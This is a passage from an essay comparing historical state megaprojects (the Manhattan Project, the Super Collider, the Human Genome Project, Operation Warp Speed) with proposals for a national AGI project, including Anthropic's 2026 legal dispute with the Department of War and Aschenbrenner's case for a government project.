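Los Alamos, Mayak and Apollo had no commercial competitors, and their deadlines came from governments worried about a foreign rival. An American AGI project might alarm China into starting its own, much as Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement prompted Beria to act in 1950. Officials who believed national survival depended on the work might then accept risks that a company's customers or the courts would not.

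People who want to slow down also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he opposes a halt because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists global coordination as the last of three steps, after outside evaluators and cooperation among democracies. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, with inspections and other checks because neither country trusts the other.

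Without such an agreement, a state project would probably replace much of the race between companies with a race between governments. That could still be an improvement if the project had a comfortable lead and someone willing to use some of it for safety. When Rickover stopped to replace the pipes on *Nautilus*, the Soviet Union was almost four years from having a nuclear submarine at sea, although he could not have known that.

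## Who controls the product and the science afterwards

The atomic scientists had almost no say in how the United States used the first bombs, but within a year they had helped defeat the Army's plan for running atomic energy in peacetime. Secrecy explains much of the difference. Before Hiroshima the scientists could appeal only to officials, but afterwards they could also go to Congress and the newspapers.

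### From Bohr to the Chicago poll

Niels Bohr was the first to take a proposal to the heads of government. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb, and thought the best way to avoid an arms race was to tell Stalin about the project, without technical details, before the weapon existed. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, carried the idea to President Roosevelt in early 1944. In May Bohr met Winston Churchill, who spent much of the half-hour arguing with his own science adviser and then dismissed Bohr. Roosevelt was friendlier that August, but in September he and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Stalin's spies had already told him about the project, so it was less secret than the two leaders thought.

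Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, joined because he feared a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany was not building one, he asked to leave and left by the end of the year. He is usually called the only scientist who quit the laboratory on moral grounds. Security officers suspected him of spying and told him not to explain his reasons to colleagues, so his departure influenced nobody at the time.

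In May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise President Truman on the bomb and on postwar policy. Its eight members included Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Four physicists advised it: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory. At lunch on May 31, some of the group spent perhaps ten minutes discussing a harmless demonstration of the bomb. They worried that it might fail, or that Japan might move prisoners of war into the area. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' houses.

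Chicago scientists objected in a report of June 11. James Franck, who chaired the group that wrote it, had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to a senior policymaker before anyone used the bomb. The Franck Report proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of many countries. It argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make an international agreement much harder. Franck and Compton took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson, so they left it with his staff. Compton added a letter pointing out that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save.

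Stimson's office passed the question to the four physicists. They replied on June 16 that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and added that scientists had no special competence in political or military questions. The committee kept its recommendation. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy, later changed his mind and asked that Japan be given a few days' warning.

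The physicists did persuade the committee on one point. They advised telling the Soviet Union and other allies about the bomb before using it, and the committee then recommended that Truman raise the subject with Stalin. On July 24 Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, much less than Bohr had wanted him to say.

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American program in 1939, tried to see Truman in May. The White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who was unmoved. Szilard then wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. By July 17, he and 69 others had signed it. Oppenheimer would not let it circulate at Los Alamos. The petition went through Compton and the Army to General Groves, who held it until August 1, a week after the order to drop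 the bomb went out on July 25. Groves then sent it to Stimson's office, where an aide filed it. Truman was abroad and never saw it.

Compton also asked for a poll of the Chicago laboratory. On July 12 its director, Farrington Daniels, put five options to 150 scientists:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb however would best end the war at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
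| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Give a public demonstration but do not use the bomb in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work secret and do not use the bomb in the war | 3 | 2% |

Altogether, 83 percent chose some kind of demonstration, but a military demonstration could mean either bombing an isolated base or destroying a city. Compton told the Army that he and most informed people also preferred the most popular option, and the poll had no effect.

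### Why their influence fell

In early 1943 the Army could not build a bomb without the scientists, who used that bargaining power to keep Los Alamos civilian. By the summer of 1945 the plants were running and the bomb designs were finished, so the bombing of Hiroshima would probably have gone ahead on the same day even if everyone at the Chicago laboratory had resigned that July.

The Chicago scientists had finished designing the reactors, their main task, well before the war ended, so they had time to think about the consequences. People at Los Alamos could still have delayed the bomb, but they were working long hours to get it ready. The scientists also disagreed, so officials could follow the four famous physicists who supported using the bomb and still say they had taken scientific advice.

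Better access to political leaders might not have helped the scientists. Bohr spoke to Roosevelt and Churchill in person and failed to persuade either. Most officials had assumed for years that they would use the bomb once they had it, and a demonstration would have meant reversing that plan in the middle of a war.

### Civilian control

In October 1945 Andrew May and Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's bill for peacetime atomic energy in Congress. It would have created a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, and set long prison terms for breaking security rules. The House committee planned to finish its hearings in one day. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill, but many younger scientists thought it would keep atomic research under the Army. They formed a federation, went to Washington, and briefed reporters and members of Congress who knew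 almost no nuclear physics. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill.

McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC had five full-time civilian members, whom the President appointed and the Senate confirmed. It owned the country's weapons plants and nearly all material that could fuel a bomb. A committee of scientists advised it.

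The scientists won less on secrecy. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while the Senate was working on the bill. Congress added a committee of military officers to watch over the AEC's weapons work, and the final law made information about atomic weapons secret as soon as anyone thought of it. Passing it on with intent to harm the United States could bring the death penalty.

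The law had assigned the work to the AEC, a civilian agency, but the President, not the scientists, decided what the work was for. In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them three months later, and Oppenheimer's opposition became one of the charges at his 1954 hearing. During the 1950s, Presidents also transferred most of the bombs from the AEC to the armed forces.

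### A plan for international ownership

Early in 1946 the State Department asked five consultants how the world could prevent a nuclear arms race. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer supplied much of the technical thinking. Their report is named after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who supervised it.

The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. The same enrichment plant or reactor can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. They proposed to put the dangerous work under one international authority:

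1. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, and would own and run the enrichment plants and the large reactors.
2. It would spread the plants among several countries. A government that seized the ones on its territory would give everyone else a warning, and other countries would have plants too.
3. Countries could still do less dangerous work, such as research with small reactors, under license.
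4. The United States would hand over its knowledge and its plants in stages, and stop making bombs at some point along the way.

Under the plan, a national enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its purpose, so cheating would be easier to recognize. The plan also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that nobody could quickly turn it into a bomb, but this proved less effective than the consultants had hoped.

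Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch added guaranteed punishment for violators and said no country should be able to veto it in the United Nations Security Council. He also weakened the provision for the authority to own mines. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19, five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require all existing ones to be destroyed within three months. Countries would punish their own violators, and the veto would stay. At the end of the year, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by 10 votes to 0, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviets.

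Some critics blame Baruch. Acheson thought the veto clause was pointless, since punishing a great power for building bombs would mean war whatever the voting rules. But Soviet officials also objected to foreign ownership and inspection, which were already in the original plan.

Others blame the United States for wanting to keep its monopoly. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveys while the Americans still had bombs. The US Navy also began testing bombs at Bikini less than three weeks after Baruch spoke. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because it would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing.

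A third explanation, which seems the most likely, is that Stalin wanted his own bomb and would have rejected any plan that stopped him. He had started his crash program ten months earlier, and a closed police state had strong reasons to keep inspectors out. Better terms would probably have made the refusal more embarrassing without preventing it. Nobody knows whether approaching the Soviets in 1944, as Bohr wanted, would have gone better.

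### Who would govern postwar research

Bush wanted scientists to keep in peacetime the freedom they had under wartime contracts. *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his July 1945 report to the President, proposed a foundation to pay for basic research (research without a practical goal), mostly at universities. The foundation's budget would grow from $33.5 million in the first year to $122.5 million in the fifth.

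Senator Harley Kilgore had been working on his own plan since 1942. He too wanted a science foundation, but thought the public should decide what it paid for and share in the results.

| | Kilgore | Bush | The 1950 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | A director the President appoints, with advisers from outside science as well | A part-time board of outsiders that picks its own director | The President appoints both the director and a 24-member board |
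| Who owns patents | Usually the government, which would license them widely | Usually the inventor or employer, with a free license for the government | Each contract settles it |
| How money is spread | Some of it divided among the states | To the best researchers, wherever they are | No formula, but an instruction to avoid "undue concentration" |

In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's design. Truman vetoed it because people outside the government would have controlled public money and he could not have chosen the director. In 1950 he signed the compromise that created the National Science Foundation (NSF).

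By then the Navy had filled much of the gap. From 1946 the Office of Naval Research gave universities contracts for basic research, let them publish most of the results and did not require the work to have military uses. Scientists who had worried about military control found the Navy easy to work with. The office's chief scientist, Alan Waterman, became the NSF's first director. But the delay left the NSF small, with a first full-year budget of $3.5 million, about a tenth of what Bush had proposed for the first year. The armed services and the AEC went on paying for most physics.

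People have revived all three of the old arguments since 2025. An executive order of August 2025 told agencies to have senior political appointees review new grants and to treat peer review as only advisory. It also told them to favor a broad range of recipients over "repeat players" and to prefer institutions with lower overhead. The National Institutes of Health had already tried to cap overhead payments at 15 percent, but courts blocked the cap. On patents, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the government take a share of what universities earn from publicly funded inventions.

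Kilgore would have recognized some of this, but he wanted to expand public research. The White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for 2026. Congress gave the agency $8.75 billion in January 2026, so the budget has changed less so far than who approves the grants.

The government no longer pays for most leading AI research. In its January strategy for military AI, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, planned to "leverage the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment". The department depends on companies that own their products and can attach conditions to them.

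### Anthropic and the Department of War

Conditions on the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, led to an open dispute in 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used special versions of Claude since March 2025 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce the limits through the software. The department knew about them when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

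The January strategy then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but kept those two. On February 24 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them as well. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it, although that law's reach is uncertain. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company.

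Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave the company's reasons. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection on weapons was that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He accepted that the department could hire someone else, and offered to help it switch.

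The department argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, within the law. It also doubted it could rely on Claude. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested that commanders call it in real time if they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic told the department it did not object to that use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department, arguing that a supplier with control over lawful uses makes operations uncertain.

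Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing the department. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here" on a contract. She also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

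On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under the other law, which defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. The majority held that the company's motives did not matter. Even without a remote switch, Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the department will need new versions. The judges also cited the danger of a restricted model stopping during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). They found that the department had acted because of a contract term, not the company's views on regulation. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority left it to the President and the Secretary of War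 to balance such risks.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The worry about new versions is reasonable, but the department tests each one before using it, and in the California case it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Its better argument is about authority, since a commander should not have to call a company during a battle. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for barring a company from its other customers' military work, which the appeals court allowed.

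On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The company is still shut out of the department's supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's broader order to contractors.

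Anthropic had advantages that the Chicago scientists lacked. It owned the product, had other customers, and could argue in public and sue. It still lost the department as a customer, and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its refusal may not have changed what the military can do with AI, because one company's limits bind the government only if it cannot buy something similar elsewhere. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, noted in February that other leading companies had reportedly accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had done so for classified work too.

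Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the rules for military AI, which would apply whichever company supplied the model. The atomic scientists had more success with Congress in 1946 than with the War Department a year earlier. But they were lobbying over a new agency that had no defender in Washington yet. Limits on military AI's use in surveillance or weapons today would have to get past a President who already opposes them.

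## Cost overruns, cancellations and the conditions for success

Congress also controls state megaprojects by deciding whether to keep funding them. In October 1993 it canceled the Superconducting Super Collider after about $2 billion of work. The Human Genome Project, under way in the same years, finished early. Both results are hard to interpret without knowing how large projects usually turn out.

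### How large projects usually turn out

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies project management at Oxford and in Copenhagen, has spent decades collecting data on this. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare estimated and actual costs for 11,011 projects in 126 countries:

cost overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) / estimated cost

The estimate is the one the owner had when making the final decision to build, and the figures leave out inflation. These are some of their 23 types of project:

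| Type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Defense | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

Only about 51 percent of the projects ran over budget. The averages are high because some projects went disastrously over budget, most clearly in information technology. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors fit a Pareto curve to the overruns, in which the chance that an over-budget project costs more than *x* times its estimate is *x*^−α. If α is 2, a quarter of those projects cost more than double their estimates and 1 percent more than ten times. If α is 1, the shares are half and 10 percent. At low values of α, the average of past overruns never stabilizes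 as more projects are added, so it is a poor guide to how much to hold in reserve. They think projects built from repeated standard units, such as solar farms, largely avoid this problem.

Results look worse when schedules and benefits are included. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Gardner, Flyvbjerg's coauthor, says 8.5 percent of projects finish on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also deliver the promised benefits. But the data on benefits are limited. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) had figures for both costs and benefits for only 327 of their 2,062 projects, and usually measured benefits in the first year of use.

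Flyvbjerg's best-known claim is the "iron law" that nine out of ten megaprojects go over budget (Flyvbjerg 2014, *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*). Newer and broader data show that about half of large projects do, so the claim is hard to apply to large projects in general. Critics also complain that outsiders cannot check the database. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, used public records on all 138 major English road schemes completed from 2001 to 2016. The median overrun was 2.4 percent, 42 percent of the schemes were on or under budget, and 93 percent of the schemes with benefit data were worth at least what they cost. Roads are among the easier projects to estimate, so these results are weak evidence about rockets, but they show that an experienced agency can keep costs under control.

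The two sides also disagree about causes. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, call that conclusion unfounded. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, accuse critics of using inconsistent baselines. Some overruns can happen without optimism or deliberate understatement. Suppose ten proposals would each cost $10 billion, and honest estimates range from $7 billion to $13 billion. A government that picks the proposals with the lowest estimates will go over budget.

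A project can go over budget and still be worthwhile. If a government expects $3 of benefits for every dollar spent and the cost rises by half, it still gets $2 for every dollar. The Manhattan Project cost more than four times what Vannevar Bush had itemized, and few people remember it as a budgeting failure. But people are less likely to remember projects that went over budget and produced nothing.

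### The Super Collider

The Super Collider was planned as a ring 87 kilometers around, where magnets would steer beams of protons into each other at record energy. Physicists hoped the collisions would reveal the Higgs boson, a particle connected with the origin of mass.

The cost estimate for the Superconducting Super Collider started at a little over $4 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993). It reached $5.9 billion in 1989 and almost $11 billion in 1993. Late in 1989 it became clear that making the design less risky would cost roughly $2 billion more. Wolfgang Panofsky, a senior accelerator physicist, suggested lowering the collision energy from 40 to 35 trillion electron volts to save hundreds of millions of dollars, but a panel of physicists insisted on the full 40. Riordan (2016), a historian of the project, thinks politics played a part in that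 decision, because CERN, the European physics laboratory, was planning a machine of 14 trillion electron volts, and the closer the American collider came to that energy, the more likely Congress was to ask why the United States didn't just join CERN's project.

The choice of site added to the cost. Fermilab, near Chicago, already had accelerators and people who knew how to build them, but the Department of Energy let the states compete and Texas won. Riordan and his coauthors estimate that starting from nothing in Texas added about $2 billion. The department estimated between $495 million and $1.03 billion, but left out the value of Fermilab's staff. Giving a project this large to Illinois without a contest would have been very difficult politically.

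The supercollider's budget also assumed $2.6 billion from foreign governments and Texas. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* reports that Texas promised $900 million and had paid $400 million by the time the project was cancelled. Foreign governments contributed little. The Reagan administration had launched the project to restore American leadership in physics, so other countries had little reason to pay for a junior role.

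Inside the laboratory, physicists clashed with engineers who had come from the shrinking defense industry and were used to stricter controls. For years the project had no proper system for tracking costs and schedules. Managers got one running after 1992, by Riordan's account, but the project already had a reputation in Congress for being out of control. Congress also tended to provide less money than planned, and the resulting delays raised the cost further.

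In 1989 the House voted 331 to 92 to start building the collider. By 1993 the Cold War was over, cutting the deficit was popular, and 81 of the 113 new members who voted on the project opposed it. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the opposition, called it good science but not "affordable science".

Cost growth alone does not explain the cancellation. The estimate for CERN's Large Hadron Collider rose from 2.8 billion to over 4.3 billion Swiss francs, and an accident in 2008 damaged its magnets, but physicists still used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN had reused an existing tunnel and had commitments from more than 20 countries before it approved the full design. Its governing council could also deal with overruns without an annual vote in a legislature.

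The United States could have afforded the Super Collider, but after Texas won the site, too few members of Congress had a reason to defend it. Riordan concludes that the collider was too big for one country, but the space station was more expensive, had many of the same problems, and kept its funding in the year the collider was cancelled. AIP points out that the station supported far more jobs, in more places.

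### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. It finished in 2003, two years early and within budget. The finished version left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that researchers could not read completely until 2022.

Laboratories could divide the Human Genome Project by chromosome, and each stretch of DNA was useful as soon as it was sequenced. If Congress had stopped the project a fifth of the way through, scientists would have had a fifth of the sequence, whereas the canceled Super Collider left more than 20 kilometers of empty tunnel. Supporters could also point to early results, such as maps that helped researchers find disease genes and the complete genome of a worm in 1998. Repeating the same task millions of times made sequencing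 cheaper. The project aimed to produce finished sequence for less than 25 cents a letter, and by November 2002 it was paying less than 9 cents.

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, brought about 50 scientists and officials from five countries to Bermuda to coordinate the sequencing of the human genome. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* describes the rules they agreed on, known as the Bermuda Principles. Laboratories would put raw sequence on the internet, usually within a day, and would not reserve first use for themselves or seek patents. Some groups worried that their governments would not allow this.

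### The race with Celera

In May 1998 Craig Venter, a former government scientist, announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the genome in three years and finish four years ahead of the public schedule. Celera planned to sell access to its database, release data every three months and patent some genes. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, skeptics said industry could do the whole job faster and more accurately.

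Sequencing machines could read only about 500 letters at a time, so both sides had to cut up the DNA, read the fragments and put them back in order. The public project used a method that relied on a map:

1. Cut the genome into large pieces of about 150,000 letters, and grow copies of each in bacteria.
2. Work out where the pieces belong, and choose an overlapping set that covers the genome.
3. Break each chosen piece into small fragments and read them.
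4. Use software to reassemble each large piece, then place it on the map.

Celera skipped the map:

1. Break the whole genome into fragments of a few standard lengths, from about 2,000 to 50,000 letters.
2. Read about 500 letters from both ends of each fragment.
3. Use software to match overlaps across the entire genome at once. The known distance between a fragment's two ends helps to bridge gaps and repeated stretches.

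Celera's method was faster but more likely to misplace similar stretches of DNA. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* recounts how the public project responded by asking for more money and producing a rough draft first. Both sides bought the same new sequencing machines from a company owned by Celera's parent.

On June 26, 2000, President Clinton announced at the White House that both sides had a first draft of the human genome, though neither had finished it. Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American public effort, stood beside him. An Energy Department official had arranged for the two sides to declare a tie.

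When the two drafts of the human genome appeared in scientific journals in February 2001, Celera's relied partly on the public project's data. Celera had read each letter of the genome about five times on average. It then downloaded the public sequence, cut it into artificial fragments equivalent to about three more readings, and combined these with its own. In 2002 three leaders of the public project argued that the artificial fragments still carried information about their original order, so Celera had not shown that its method worked alone. Celera's scientists disagreed, and in 2004 they published a largely successful version made only from the company's data. Celera's restrictions prevented the public project from using the company's data in the same way.

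The economist Heidi Williams estimated the effect of those restrictions in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), which studied roughly 1,700 genes that Celera sequenced first. Academics could use the data for free but could not pass it on, and companies had to pay. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, by 2003 at the latest. Williams compared these genes with others that the public project had sequenced in the same period, and with themselves before and after the restrictions ended. Both methods suggested that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and diagnostic tests by about 20 to 30 percent.

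Williams's result concerns Celera's database terms, not intellectual property in general. In later work with Bhaven Sampat, she found that patents on genes had little effect on follow-on research. The Celera result also doesn't show that the company did harm overall, since some genes might have become available later without it.

Competition from Celera probably sped up the public Human Genome Project, though Celera's effort cost much less because it could use the public data for free. The free data also ruined Celera's plan to sell access to its own. Venter left in 2002, the company moved into drug development, and it released its sequence in 2005. If the government had withdrawn in 1998, scientists would probably have had to pay for access to the genome for years.

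A state AI project that competed with companies would have a harder choice than the public genome project did. Publishing its models would keep companies from controlling access, as the Bermuda rules did for DNA sequences, but would also give the models to foreign rivals and criminals. Keeping them secret would make the project one more competitor. A faster race might also do harm in AI, whereas it did almost none in DNA sequencing.

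### A nuclear aircraft nobody needed

From 1946 the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission tried to build a nuclear-powered airplane that could stay in the air for days without refueling. The *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, puts the cost at about $1.04 billion over 15 years. Contractors ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but nobody ever built or flew a nuclear-powered airplane.

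The program's goal kept changing between general research and a weapon the Air Force could use soon. When the Commission asked the Defense Department what it wanted, the department once took more than two years to answer. In 1959 a congressional committee found that the program still had no firm objectives. Shifting plans also left about $17 million worth of new facilities with little or no use.

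The heavy shielding needed to protect the crew from the reactor made the nuclear-powered aircraft very difficult to engineer, while long-range missiles and aerial refueling were removing the need for it. President Kennedy canceled it in March 1961. According to Time's *Grounded by the Budget*, he told Congress that a first experimental flight would take at least another billion dollars and that a useful military aircraft was still "very remote". The Navy had put a reactor to sea six years earlier. A submarine can carry the weight, and it benefits greatly underwater from engines that don't need air.

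### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine program, began in May 2020. It backed six vaccines in parallel, two for each of three technologies. The government paid for much of the work of developing Moderna's vaccine. It gave Pfizer no development money, but promised $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine.

Regulators authorized both vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A third followed in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022, while the other two never reached American patients. But officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 and reached only about 3 million.

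By late 2020 the program had a budget of around $18 billion. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) cites an estimate that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion through 2021. One percent of that is $160 billion, almost nine times the budget. The government can't take full credit for any such saving, because Pfizer might have been about as fast without the order. Both early vaccines also relied on years of prior research, including government work on the spike proteins of related viruses.

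### Testing the conditions for success

The economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could reach the Moon could not fix poverty and bad schools in its cities. Part of his answer was that people disagreed about what to do. He also argued that spending more would not be enough, because nobody had the kind of knowledge about teaching poor children well that engineers had about building rockets.

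Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson turned this into advice in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes* (2008). A technology is likely to solve a social problem if the technology itself produces most of the effect, if people can agree on whether it has succeeded, and if research can improve a method that already works. They gave vaccination as an example that meets these conditions and teaching children to read as one that does not. Warp Speed is a good test of the rules because it came 12 years later. The vaccines arrived quickly, while contact tracing and safe schooling, which depended much more on local organization, went badly.

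David Mowery, Nelson and Ben Martin argued in *Technology Policy and Global Warming* (2010) that the Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor models for climate policy. They pointed out that clean energy has to win over private buyers, a difference in customers that Stine also noted, and that the technology has to keep improving for decades.

These works suggest three conditions for success: a clear test of whether the goal has been met, a sufficient scientific base and a single customer. The collider and the genome project suggest two more, work that can be divided and lasting political support. The ratings below are judgments made with hindsight.

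| Project | Clear end test | Scientific base | One customer | Divisible work | Lasting support | Reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warp Speed vaccines | Yes | Yes | One buyer, many users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Super Collider | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
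| Nuclear aircraft | No | No | Yes, but undecided | No | Unsteady | No |

All four successful projects had a clear test of whether they had met their goal and enough existing science to start from. The nuclear aircraft had neither, and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative also lacked some of the science it needed. But the Super Collider had both and still failed, so these two conditions don't guarantee success.

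Having one customer seems less important than Mowery, Nelson and Martin suggest, at least for research. Thousands of laboratories used the genome data without needing persuasion, because the data were free and fitted work they were already doing. Having one customer matters more when users have to pay or change their habits. Even then, a product can spread if it gets cheap enough, as solar panels have.

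Divisible work and political support may partly substitute for each other. The Manhattan Project and Apollo produced little of what they had promised until near the end, but kept their support that long. A project that can deliver in pieces loses less if support runs out. The Super Collider could not deliver in pieces, and it lost its support. It is hard to tell whether losing support causes failure, however, because projects often lose it when they are already failing for other reasons. With only six cases, other explanations would fit the table equally well. A project can meet most of these conditions and still be a poor use of resources, as the V-2 was.

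The scientific base is the hardest condition to judge in advance. DuPont's managers understood the problem of making plutonium better than almost anyone, yet they doubted it would be ready in time. One useful sign is a small working version of the hardest part. Enrico Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942, before the Army built the plutonium plants, and scientists sequenced a worm's whole genome before they sequenced most of the human genome. The nuclear aircraft program ran its engines on the ground for years, but nobody had done the hardest part, which was making the reactor and its shielding light enough to fly.

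## Designs for a national or international AGI project

Companies already train very capable models, so an AGI project would start with a working version of its hardest part, which the nuclear aircraft program never had. It would still lack an agreed test for when it was finished. Proposed designs differ mainly on who should own the work and whether there should be one project or many.

### The case for an American project

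Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in 2024 in "The Project", a chapter of his online essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecasts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily and to work with the government roughly as Boeing works with the Pentagon. He doesn't expect the military to employ the researchers directly. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

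His strongest argument is about command. He expects AI much smarter than people to be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in the world, and thinks no chief executive should control it. Democracies put armies under elected governments, and they don't keep nuclear weapons in check by letting several companies own some. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. The boards that AI companies designed to restrain themselves, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. (In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days.)

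Aschenbrenner also thinks that companies can't keep out a determined foreign intelligence service and that ordinary regulation would be too slow. If AI were improving every week, someone might have to use ambiguous evidence to decide whether to delay a training run by three months, just as news arrived that a rival had stolen the model.

His forecast has been fairly accurate about the technology but less so about the politics. He expected models to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and the best ones now do. The US government has become much more involved in AI, but as a customer, an export regulator and a party to lawsuits. The companies have not merged, and private investors are paying for the data centers. His deadline for the project has not passed.

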